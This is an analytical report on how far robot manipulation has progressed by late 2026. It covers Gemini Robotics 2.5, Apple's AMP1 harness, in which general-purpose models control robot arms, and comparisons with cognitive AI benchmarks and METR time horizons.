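Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on November 10, 2026. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, success rates rose by 30% to 100% depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. The gains in success rate are relative, so a 100% gain means the rate doubled, for instance from 35% to 70%.

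| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Moving a hanging mug to a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brushing trash into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

These examples make the model look better than it is. Even on the mug task, which had the smallest relative improvement of the seven, it improved by about 160%, more than the average for any type of task. The earlier model's zero for the dustpan is also hard to reconcile with the 32% that Gemini Robotics 2 reportedly achieved with one in July, so the two tests probably used different equipment or a different version of the task. Still, a robot that can serve pastries with tongs every time and hang up a cardigan more than half the time is well ahead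 of anything from 2022.

Folding trousers in 40% of attempts falls short of the "human-level dexterity" that Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises. Rao's distant goal is unlikely to have been reached within four months.

DeepMind also tested the model on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, which makes the Apollo 2 humanoid. The humanoid took metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the line needed them and put each in the right slot of a container, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. It succeeded 96% of the time, though DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials.

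智东西 reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model needed only a few weeks of additional training for the job and performed only slightly worse on the real line. That small drop may matter more than the 96%, since robots have often done well in a laboratory and badly outside it. But a factory is a much easier setting than a home, because the bins can be arranged to suit the robot and the brackets are rigid and always the same shape. A 96% success rate is also not high for a production line. If that rate applies to each bracket separately, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time.

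### What works outside the lab

Because a robot that impresses in a demonstration may still be useless to a customer, Rivière and Denain looked at what robots could do reliably enough to deploy as of February 2026. They considered reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and gave each task one of five grades, from "early research stage" to "production deployment." They counted only robots that act autonomously, which excludes most industrial robots because those repeat a fixed script. Eleven of their tasks involve manipulation.

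| Task | Grade in February 2026 | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing warehouse items | Production deployment | Over 99% reliable, at close to human speed |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% accurate in an uncut one-hour video, four times slower than a person |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, 75% with harder items such as jeans |
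| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Robots had done every part, including in unfamiliar homes, but often not on the first try |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Robots had used only ports that are easy to reach |
| Inserting small objects precisely | Significant limits in lab | Separate demonstrations with keys, earphones and shoelaces, without transfer |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot could do the dishes, the storing and the surfaces |
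| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had taken a bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Robots spilled water and poured it on leaves |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | One robot positioned planks while a person did the screwing |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | No robot had made a whole pasta dish or salad |

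None of the tasks was graded "pilot deployment," the stage between the lab and full production. Among robots that mainly move around, food delivery by wheeled robots and drones was at that stage, and underwater inspection was already in production. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can be ten centimeters off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

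The only manipulation task in production is the one Amazon set in its 2015 contest. Amazon's Vulcan robot now picks and stows a huge variety of products, and it adjusts its grip for fragile ones such as a bag of Skittles. The best robot in the 2015 contest was more than ten times slower than a person and failed with one product in six. Vulcan works at close to human speed, and the roboticists Rivière and Denain interviewed estimated that such systems are more than 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%. When Vulcan can't handle something, it calls a person. Its surroundings still make the task much easier, because it works in an area that people do not enter and can barely move from its spot.

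Other robots have become similarly reliable by doing only one task. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, succeeding 99.4% of the time at about 60% of human speed. The company's robots have since folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers. CATL, a battery maker, says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability and as fast as people do, even though the cables are flexible.

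Most other robots are slow, typically taking three to ten times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain don't regard this as the main obstacle, because a robot can work for 20 hours a day. That amounts to nearly seven hours of human work at a third of human speed, close to a full shift, but only two hours at a tenth. Speed matters even less in a home, because the laundry can take all afternoon if nobody has to be there.

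They consider transfer to new homes and objects the main obstacle. A warehouse can stay the same for years, but people buy new pans and rearrange their furniture. In February, there was good evidence of such transfer only for tidying and laundry, and most of it came from Physical Intelligence. Pretraining on many tasks seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute compared a policy that had trained broadly before specializing with single-task policies, using 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The broadly trained policy did at least as well on nearly every task.

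Average success rates for "household tasks" are less informative than they seem because they depend on which tasks are tested and how much the robot has practiced. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its failure rate from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. A few months earlier, Physical Intelligence's robots failed at 48% of their Olympic attempts after hours of practice on each task. We can't tell from either figure how well a robot would do during a week in an ordinary home.

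The narrower version of Moravec's claim, that machines mastered much reasoning while failing at manipulation, therefore needs updating. Robots can now be very reliable at one task in a stable setting, or moderately reliable at many tasks in unfamiliar settings. A household robot would need roughly the breadth of π0.7 and the reliability of Vulcan, and none of the systems here has both. Generalist models that command arms directly might be another way to achieve that breadth.

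Some of the February grades also rest on outdated evidence. Robots have since done both of the steps that were missing for taking out the trash. π0.7 can replace the bag in a trash can, which includes taking the old one out, and Gemini Robotics 2 can tie a bag shut, though in fewer than half of its attempts. The grade is probably still right, since neither system has done the whole job, including the walk to the outdoor bin.

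Robots have also improved slightly at cooking. In the demonstrations that Rivière and Denain reviewed, even the most capable system relied on people to peel and cut the ingredients. π0.7 can peel carrots, cucumbers and zucchini, and can slice a zucchini all the way through. No robot had previously shown that it could learn a new recipe from a few examples. π0.7's air fryer lessons come closer to this, although the recipe only involves putting a sweet potato in a basket.

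The Mercedes-Benz trial would fit somewhere between "validated in lab" and "pilot deployment," because the humanoid worked on real production lines but the companies described the trial as a proof of concept. It doesn't change the grade for sorting packages, which come in many shapes and are sometimes soft. The trial does add an example of a humanoid doing useful factory work with a general-purpose VLA after weeks of preparation, though it was less reliable than Vulcan already is in warehouses.

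## Can general-purpose AI models control robots directly?

Generalist models can now command a robot arm directly, and on many tabletop tasks they succeed more often than policies trained specifically for robots. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic had models move a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, and the best model succeeded in 5.5% of attempts (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, *Claude plays robotics*, 2026). Four months later, *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) described a system at Apple that succeeded in 95.2% of attempts at modified tasks from the same benchmark. Using a real arm, the system also moved its own pieces in a game of chess, which Deep Blue had needed a person to do. It won the game and then put the pieces away in the correct drawers.

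### Three ways to use a generalist model

The most cautious way to use a generalist model on a robot is to let it choose among ready-made skills. Engineers supply either routines for actions such as grasping and placing or a trained vision-language-action (VLA) model, and the generalist model decides what to run and in what order. It can change the plan when something goes wrong, but it can only do what the supplied skills allow. For example, if the robot can only grasp from above and has no routine for pushing, the model can't get it to move a flat book off a table.

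A model can also write a control program in advance. The program may react to what the cameras show, but the model has no further control once it is running. If the program is written for a sliding door and the door swings instead, the robot may keep pulling. Such programs used to depend on ready-made parts too. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a test from early 2026 in which models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs for seven tasks and mostly failed unless people had supplied the parts.

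In an agentic manipulation policy, the model controls the robot throughout the task. This gives the model the most freedom, but it has to estimate distances and angles itself, and the robot has to wait for the model's output.

### How Apple's system picks up a banana

Apple's AMP1 is a harness, meaning software that connects a generalist model to a robot. Bagherieh and colleagues mostly paired it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the main tests, every attempt was zero-shot.

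The model writes short Python programs, which the harness runs. A program can fetch camera images, the distance to each visible point, and the measured position of the arm and gripper. The harness merges the distance readings into a rough three-dimensional map of the scene and lists the objects in it with their sizes, colors and positions. The list is sometimes wrong, for example when two touching objects appear as one, but the model can correct it.

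To move the arm, the model writes a series of waypoints. Each gives a position for the fingertips, the direction the gripper should face, the time it should arrive and whether it should be open or closed. The harness fills in the path between waypoints and calculates every joint angle. It rejects motions that are too fast or out of reach and reports why, so the model can fix them. The harness doesn't suggest where to grip an object, and it has no routines for grasping, pushing or placing.

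In one simulated episode, Opus 5.5 put a banana in a bowl over eight rounds of writing a program and reading the result. It read the instruction, listed the objects, looked at two camera views and then measured the banana. The model reasoned that the center of the curved banana might lie in empty space, so it chose the nearest point on the banana and planned to close the fingers across the narrow side. Before moving, it checked the plan for collisions and found that the gripper would touch the table, so it raised the grip slightly.

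Once the arm was in place, the model used the robot's wrist camera to check that the banana was between the fingers, then closed the gripper and lifted. After the lift, the gripper had closed further than before, which the model took as a sign that the banana had slipped or turned. It looked at the scene again to find the bowl, estimated that the banana now hung about 7 centimeters below the gripper, and carried it high enough to clear the rim. Then it lowered the banana and let go.

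### Getting hold of a flat book

A book lying flat on a table is hard for a two-fingered gripper to pick up. The gripper on Apple's real arm opens to 85 millimeters, which is narrower than most books, and it can't grip the book by its thickness because the table blocks the lower finger. AMP1 pushed the book until part of it hung over the edge. The robot could then place one finger above the book and one below, pick it up, and shelve it.

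The push serves only to make a later step possible. It doesn't have to bring the book closer to the shelf, so a robot that always moves objects toward their goal might never try it. Roboticists have long known this technique, which they call pre-grasp manipulation, and the model's training data may well have included descriptions of it. But nothing in AMP1's prompt or harness mentions it, so the model had to work out that it applied here.

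Apple's measured trials included a similar problem. The robot had to put an upside-down bowl on a plate, but the bowl was on top of a bin and too wide to grip where it lay. In one attempt, AMP1 slid the bowl until its rim stuck out past the bin, then gripped the rim. In another, it dragged the plate up against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. AMP1 succeeded in seven of nine attempts, while a VLA succeeded in two and a WAM in none. In both of AMP1's failures, the bowl rolled off the table.

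AMP1 rarely needs to be this inventive. With Opus 5.5, it pushed objects in only 4% of 1,200 simulated episodes, but measured a container before putting something into it in 66% of them.

### How often it succeeds

The main simulated test was RoboLab-120, a set of 120 tabletop tasks. AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 85.6% of attempts. The best VLA on the public leaderboard had reached 49.2% and the best WAM 42.9%. When the instructions were vague, the WAM's success rate fell to 28.4%, but AMP1's fell only to 84.0%. AMP1 had distance measurements, which specialized policies usually lack, but Opus 5.5 still succeeded in 75.8% of attempts with ordinary color images alone, so the measurements don't explain AMP1's lead.

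Bagherieh and colleagues used a real arm to compare AMP1 with π0.5 (Physical Intelligence's VLA) and FLUX 3 Action (the WAM from the leaderboard). Each system attempted each of 12 tasks nine times.

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 | AMP1's average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube and a banana in a bowl | 9 | 9 | 9 | 182 seconds |
| Put all the tools except the hammer in a bin | 3 | 2 | 9 | 403 seconds |
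| Pour blue cubes onto a plate | 1 | 5 | 7 | 235 seconds |
| Put an upside-down bowl on a plate | 2 | 0 | 7 | 484 seconds |
| Push four cubes into a straight row with a spatula | 0 | 0 | 9 | 601 seconds |
| Cover each cube with a cup, then uncover the yellow one | 0 | 0 | 9 | 226 seconds |
| **All 12 tasks (108 attempts)** | **30** | **49** | **104** | **280 seconds** |

When the arm hits something too hard, its controller stops it. AMP1 could clear the error and continue, but a stop ended the attempt for the other two systems. This gave AMP1 an advantage, but even without it, AMP1 succeeded in 94 of 108 attempts, almost twice as many as FLUX 3 Action. Apple also designed the 12 tasks itself, and many of them require working out which objects to move or in what order. All three systems succeeded every time on the cube and banana tasks, where there was little to work out.

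### What a stronger model and a memory add

AMP1's success rate depends heavily on the model it uses. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82.8% of attempts on RoboLab-120, while the older Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2% with the same harness. The weakest of the 13 models tested succeeded in 12.8%. More time to reason also helped, raising Opus 5.5's success rate by 14.6 percentage points.

Bagherieh and colleagues also offered the models ready-made routines for grasping and placing. The six weakest models improved, by up to 17.6 points, but the four strongest got worse, by up to 7.5. A routine that automatically retries a failed grasp hides what went wrong, and a strong model does better if it can see the mistake and correct it.

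They conclude that the choice of model matters far more than the harness, but this holds only for the versions of AMP1 they compared. Astranomy, a system from NVIDIA, prompts the model for one small movement at a time and doesn't let it write code. With Opus 5.5, Astranomy succeeded in 25.3% of attempts on 30 of the RoboLab tasks, while AMP1 succeeded in 84.7% on the same tasks. That difference is larger than the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5.

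AMP1 can also improve with practice. On RoboDojo, a harder set of 42 simulated tasks for two arms, it initially succeeded in 26.4% of attempts. The researchers then gave it a folder for notes and code and let it practice each task up to 48 times, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded. Its success rate on new layouts rose to 84.1%, compared with 68.9% for the best entry on the public leaderboard.

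In one mahjong task, the robot had to pick up a tile and stand it at the end of a row. Before practice, it succeeded 10% of the time. The model compared images from a failed and a successful attempt, found that the tile was upside down in the failed one, and wrote down which end was the top. After one more lesson, about when to open the gripper, the robot succeeded every time.

Some lessons carried over to other tasks. In a separate test, AMP1 attempted each of the 42 tasks once and kept only general notes, which raised its overall success rate to 57.6%. After ten tasks, its success rate on the last twelve rose from 24% to 47%, although it had not yet tried any of those twelve.

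### Slow, and clumsy with anything delicate

AMP1's successful attempts with the real arm took 280 seconds on average, and for 211 of those the arm stood still while the model reasoned and processed images. AMP1 took three minutes to put the cube and the banana in the bowl, while the VLA and the WAM took 30 seconds or less. The model also can't change a movement once it has begun, so it can't react when an object slips or follow one that is moving. Bagherieh and colleagues accept that this makes such systems impractical for now, though they expect reasoning to get much cheaper. They add that a fast policy that fails at every other task is also impractical.

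The real tasks mostly involved picking up, pushing and pouring rigid objects with a two-fingered gripper. They required little speed, touch or fine control of force.

Bagherieh and colleagues also reviewed all of Gemini 4 Argon's 173 failures on RoboLab-120 and blamed the benchmark for 121. In 44 of these, the automatic check rejected a result that satisfied the instruction. In the other 77, the object was unsuitable for the gripper, such as a pomegranate wider than the gripper could open or a heavy drill that slipped out. Blaming the benchmark for those 77 seems odd, since a person could pick up either object with one hand. If they are counted as handling failures, along with dropped objects, collisions and objects that stuck to the fingers, handling accounts for at least 102 of the 173. The model misread the instruction or the scene in only seven.

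Robocurve, a company that evaluates AI models on robots, got weaker results from some of the same models. Its paper *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on six tasks with a real two-armed robot. A model could send the arms to one position at a time and had 40 actions per task. The best models, which included Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 45% to 48% with partial credit but rarely finished a task. They usually identified the right next step but ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as squeezing the curved cap of a pen so that it shot out of reach. In a task that required standing bottles upright, which the robot's limited reach made unusually difficult, the models stood one bottle up in 6 of 180 trials and never stood up two.

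Between July and October 2026, the best score in this test doubled about every 54 days. The fastest model's rate of work also rose by a factor of 4.4, and the lowest cost per task step fell by a factor of 6.2. Four months is a short period for estimating a trend, and a score of 48% can double only once more.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has been especially uneven. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on all 42 RoboDojo tasks in September. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 specialized policies then on the leaderboard. It did much better than they did on tasks that depend on understanding language. For example, it stacked blocks as described in 40% of attempts, compared with 2.7% for the best specialized policy. But it succeeded in only 4% of attempts at precision tasks, compared with 20.4% for a VLA called GalaxeaVLA. It never succeeded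 at inserting tubes, which one specialized policy did in 59.3% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robot arms, but stopped after it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged the equipment.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests on eight real robots, again without demonstrations. Astra moved rigid objects successfully in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth with one arm in two of four trials, and failed in all 11 attempts to insert a plug. With a pair of humanlike hands, it couldn't grasp anything in three attempts. After people wrote grasping routines for the hands, it succeeded three times out of three.

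The same team got much higher scores in simulation. Given demonstrations and ten times the usual number of steps, Astra succeeded in 81.9% of attempts on RoboDojo, roughly three times its rate with the usual number. But the simulator pauses while the model computes its next action, and nothing breaks when an attempt fails. On the real robots, collisions and overheated motors ended some trials. The team also built a simulated apartment where time kept running. There, Astra detected that a frying egg had set and chose to turn off the burner, but it did so about 90 seconds late, and the egg burned.

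Humanoids are even harder to control because they have to balance. Berman and colleagues estimated that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay upright, and the models they tested could issue less than one a second. A separate controller therefore usually handles balance and walking, while the generalist model chooses where to go and what to pick up. With this arrangement, Astra completed two of three manipulation trials on a real humanoid, but a single trial took over an hour, and about 90% of that time went to the model's reasoning.

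### Was reasoning the missing part?

AMP1's results suggest that many failures that looked like clumsiness were failures to work out what to do. In the real trials, AMP1 used the same kind of arm and gripper as the VLA and the WAM, and it has no trained motor skill. Its movements are simple paths between waypoints, which industrial robots could follow decades ago. If such paths are enough to complete a task, the hardware was adequate and the movements were not especially difficult. The specialized policies also made mistakes that had little to do with movement. When told to put away every tool except the hammer, both sometimes picked up the hammer.

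Jang (2026) points out in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* that the models that succeeded are the same ones millions of people use for other work. Nobody had specialized them for controlling robots, so their skill with robot arms presumably came mostly from general ability.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLAs and a WAM in simulated homes and found similar mistakes. The tests used only scenes that a planning program with full knowledge of the scene could solve, so the arm was physically capable of every task. No policy succeeded in more than 30% of attempts at any of the eight tasks. With five or more other objects near the target, success rates fell by over half, mainly because the robot went for the wrong object. The policies never retrieved an object from inside a closed container, and they almost never managed to stack blocks with the larger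 ones at the bottom.

These failures could come from a lack of experience as much as a lack of reasoning. All five policies had trained on the same robot dataset, in which such situations are rare, and Guru and colleagues suspect this caused the failures. They also didn't let a generalist model control the arm, so their results can't show that one would have done better.

Robocurve's bowl-stacking test isolates judgment more cleanly. Every model identified the right grasp, which was to pinch a bowl by its wall. But the wall was so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it had caught the bowl or missed. The stronger models lifted the bowl slightly to check. The weaker ones often treated the grasp as a miss and tried again to grasp a bowl they were already holding. All five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials, while none of the four weaker ones did so in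 more than 25%.

The models may have lacked more than reasoning, though. Berman and colleagues found that extra time to reason made little difference to how well most models controlled a robot arm. The models improved far more when given a pointer that they could move over the camera image to read the distance to any spot. With this tool, the best model's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Those models needed to know exactly where things were. AMP1 also supplies such measurements, which may be one reason Opus 5.5 does so much better with it than with Astranomy.

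An experiment that combined GPT-6 Astra with π0.5 also suggests that planning was not the main problem. On RoboDojo, π0.5 alone succeeded in 6.9% of attempts and Astra alone in 15.6%. When Astra only set goals for π0.5 to carry out, the success rate was 5.8%, so better planning alone did not help. When Astra reviewed and corrected the movements that π0.5 proposed, the rate rose to 25.8%. Giving Astra demonstrations as well raised it to 54.2%, but Astra with the demonstrations and without π0.5 reached only 29.7%. π0.5 evidently contributed information about movement that Astra lacked, even though it did badly on its own.

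A skeptic could reply that AMP1 did well because its tasks didn't require difficult motor skills. The failures on RoboLab-120 support this, since few came from misunderstanding and most of the rest came from trouble gripping and moving objects. Even *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), an early paper in favor of the approach, concluded only that general-purpose agents are good enough for tasks that consist mainly of deliberate planning.

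The skeptic's reply fits Apple's real trials well but is too strong as a claim about all generalist models. RoboDojo includes precision tasks, and AMP1 reached 84.1% on the whole set after practice. Astra improved most on precision tasks when it had more steps, so it could often correct a near miss given the chance. Leet and colleagues also summarize a study by Jia and colleagues, who let Astra control real arms by writing programs as well as commanding positions. The five tasks included assembling parts, throwing objects at a target and folding towels. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of the eight versions tested, though attempts took tens of minutes.

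Robots therefore seem to have failed at moving rigid objects around a table because they lacked reasoning, in the broad sense that includes measuring and checking. There is much less evidence that this explains their failures at tasks that depend on delicate contact. One way to test this would be to give a generalist model the tasks that troubled Gemini Robotics 2, such as screwing in a light bulb with a five-fingered hand, and let it take as long as it needed. Astra's 11 failures with the plug, in trials that normally allowed up to an hour, suggest that extra time to think would often not be enough.

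## Has the gap to cognitive AI narrowed?

Robots have improved quickly since 2024, but cognitive AI has too, and overall it is probably further ahead of robots now than it was then. The clearest exception is moving rigid objects around a table, where the generalist models that write code and prove theorems also control robots well.

Robot manipulation and cognitive AI have no common scale, so a comparison has to combine several partial measures: scores on difficult tests, the length of task a system can finish unaided, its speed relative to a person's, and how much paid work it does.

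### Scores on difficult tests

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent succeeds if its result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so about half of the rise came with a single release.

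ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

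| Test | Earlier best | Later best | Changes in the test or setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | Anthropic ran its own model at high effort |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) | Standard setup; GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | Epoch AI revised the problems in between |

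Robot tests are rarely used long enough to provide pairs like these. The closest is RoboLab-120, the set of simulated tabletop tasks on which Apple tested AMP1. Bagherieh and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeds in 28.0% of attempts on it, compared with 85.6% for AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon.

### The same gains in odds

Percentage points are a poor way to compare these changes, because going from 1% to 11% is a bigger achievement than going from 50% to 60%. Statisticians often use odds instead, which are the number of successes for each failure. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4.

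On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success rose by a factor of about 27, from 0.026 (2.5/97.5) to 0.70 (41.3/58.7). On RoboLab-120, they rose by a factor of about 15, from 0.39 (28.0/72.0) to 5.9 (85.6/14.4).

| | Remote Labor Index | RoboLab-120 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 38.8 | 57.6 |
| Success rate multiplied by | 16.5 | 3.1 |
| Failure rate divided by | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Odds multiplied by | 27 | 15 |

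The last row is the product of the two above it. Robots did better by points gained and failures eliminated, while cognitive AI did better by growth in successes and by odds, so someone could choose a measure to support either conclusion.

Even the odds can't rank the two fields, because the same improvement in ability moves the odds more on some tests than on others. METR uses a model that shows why. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *h* is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, then an AI's success rate *p* follows

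ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β × log₂(*h* / *t*)

The slope β describes how strongly success depends on task length. It averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks, so each doubling of *h*, the task length an AI can handle, multiplies its odds of success on any given task by 1.8. With that slope, a factor of 27 means about 5.5 doublings of *h*, and a factor of 15 means about 4.5. But if the slope for the robot test were 0.4, its factor of 15 would mean 6.8 doublings, and the robots would have improved more. METR found that slopes differ a lot between tests, and nobody appears to have measured them for these two.

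The comparison also depends on the choice of tests. Researchers usually build tests that existing models do poorly on, since a test on which every model already scored 90% would attract little interest. METR suspects that they also favor areas where progress is likely within months, and notes that test tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models on them. Within cognitive AI alone, the odds rose by a factor of at least 370 on ARC-AGI-3 and about 770 on FrontierMath Tier 4. The difference between 27 and 15 is small compared with that range.

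A few flawed tasks can also distort the result, especially when success rates are high. Bagherieh and colleagues identified 25 RoboLab tasks with an unreliable check or an object unsuited to the gripper. On the other 95 tasks, AMP1 succeeded in 914 of 950 attempts. Its odds of success on those tasks were about 25 to 1, more than four times its odds on the full set.

The two robot systems are also different types, since π0.5 is a specialized policy and AMP1 uses a general model that can reason for minutes. The best policy trained on robot data, Lakeside, scores 51.0% on the public leaderboard. Its odds are only 2.7 times π0.5's, so most of the factor of 15 came from switching to a different type of system.

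A fairer comparison uses general models for both robot control and cognitive work. With the same Apple harness, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in 82.8%, which multiplies the odds of success by about 9. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score shortly before Opus 4.5 came out was 2.5%, and Opus 5.5 scored 21%, which multiplies the odds by about 10. These are still different tests, and Apple built its harness when the newer models already existed, so it may suit them better. But there is no sign in these results that general models are improving more slowly at controlling robots than at freelance work.

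### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's main measure of progress is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI completes successfully half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours about ten weeks later. As recently as January, Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

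METR then began to run out of long tasks and warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with a suite that includes much longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra can finish some of these that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

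The individual time horizon estimates are very imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20 for Opus 4.5, and from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The trend is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

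However, doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

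AI also does far worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents help the company's own researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on this work is a few hours at most, not a week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time and found that estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. His numbers imply internal figures of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. These gaps are large enough to matter, even though Naam had to derive the benchmark estimates from a general index of AI capability and critics objected that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

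### Is there a time horizon for robots?

Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for robot manipulation. METR's 2025 comparison of fields included data on RLBench, a set of simulated robot tasks, but METR drew no conclusions from that data. The comparison's closest physical example is driving, where METR counted an hour without a human takeover as success at an hour-long task.

The same method gives a surprisingly long horizon for folding napkins. DYNA's robot failed about five times in 24 hours, or once every 4.7 hours. If failures are random, the robot has a 50% chance of working for 3.3 hours without one. It works at 60% of human speed, so a person could do the same amount of folding in about two hours.

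But by METR's standard, a robot that folds napkins for two hours is repeating a task that lasts only as long as it takes to fold one napkin. METR likewise counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The parts of a long task depend on each other, as in debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem. One could make the same objection to the driving estimate.

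Apple's trials allow a very rough estimate of how far robots lag on tasks they haven't practiced. In AMP1's successful attempts, the arm moved for an average of 69 seconds. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, so a person would probably need less than half a minute. METR's software horizon was about 100 minutes in early 2025 and had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have been half a minute in late 2020, which puts robots about six years behind. If the doublings had already sped up in 2024, as METR suspected, the lag is closer to five years. AMP1 succeeded far more than half the time, so its true horizon is longer and its lag on tasks like these is shorter.

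It's even harder to say whether this lag has grown. In 2022, Google's RT-1 could follow unfamiliar instructions for tasks like picking up a can, which takes a person perhaps three seconds. Robots took four years to progress from three-second tasks to thirty-second ones. If the length of tasks that software agents can do doubles every seven months, they would have made the same gain in about two years, so the lag would have grown by two years. But RT-1 worked in kitchens similar to those it had trained in, while AMP1 had no training on robot demonstrations. The calculation ignores that gain in breadth, which may be more important than the gain in task length.

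METR did measure a lag for one kind of computer work, operating ordinary software and websites. In March 2025, agents' time horizons on these tasks were about 50 times shorter than in mathematics or programming. They were doubling at a similar rate, so the lag stayed at about two years even as the difference in minutes grew. As with robots, part of the difficulty was carrying out actions accurately. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the tests, reported inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures, often after the agent had planned the right steps.

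### Speed

AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the computer tasks they complete, according to METR. They type faster and also take fewer steps, because they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A robot moving cups across a table can't skip steps in this way, because it has to carry each one.

Most robots are slower than people, though Rivière and Denain found that the difference varies widely. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, appears to be faster than a person. Figure's humanoid is about 40% slower at loading a dishwasher. Physical Intelligence's robot took about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt.

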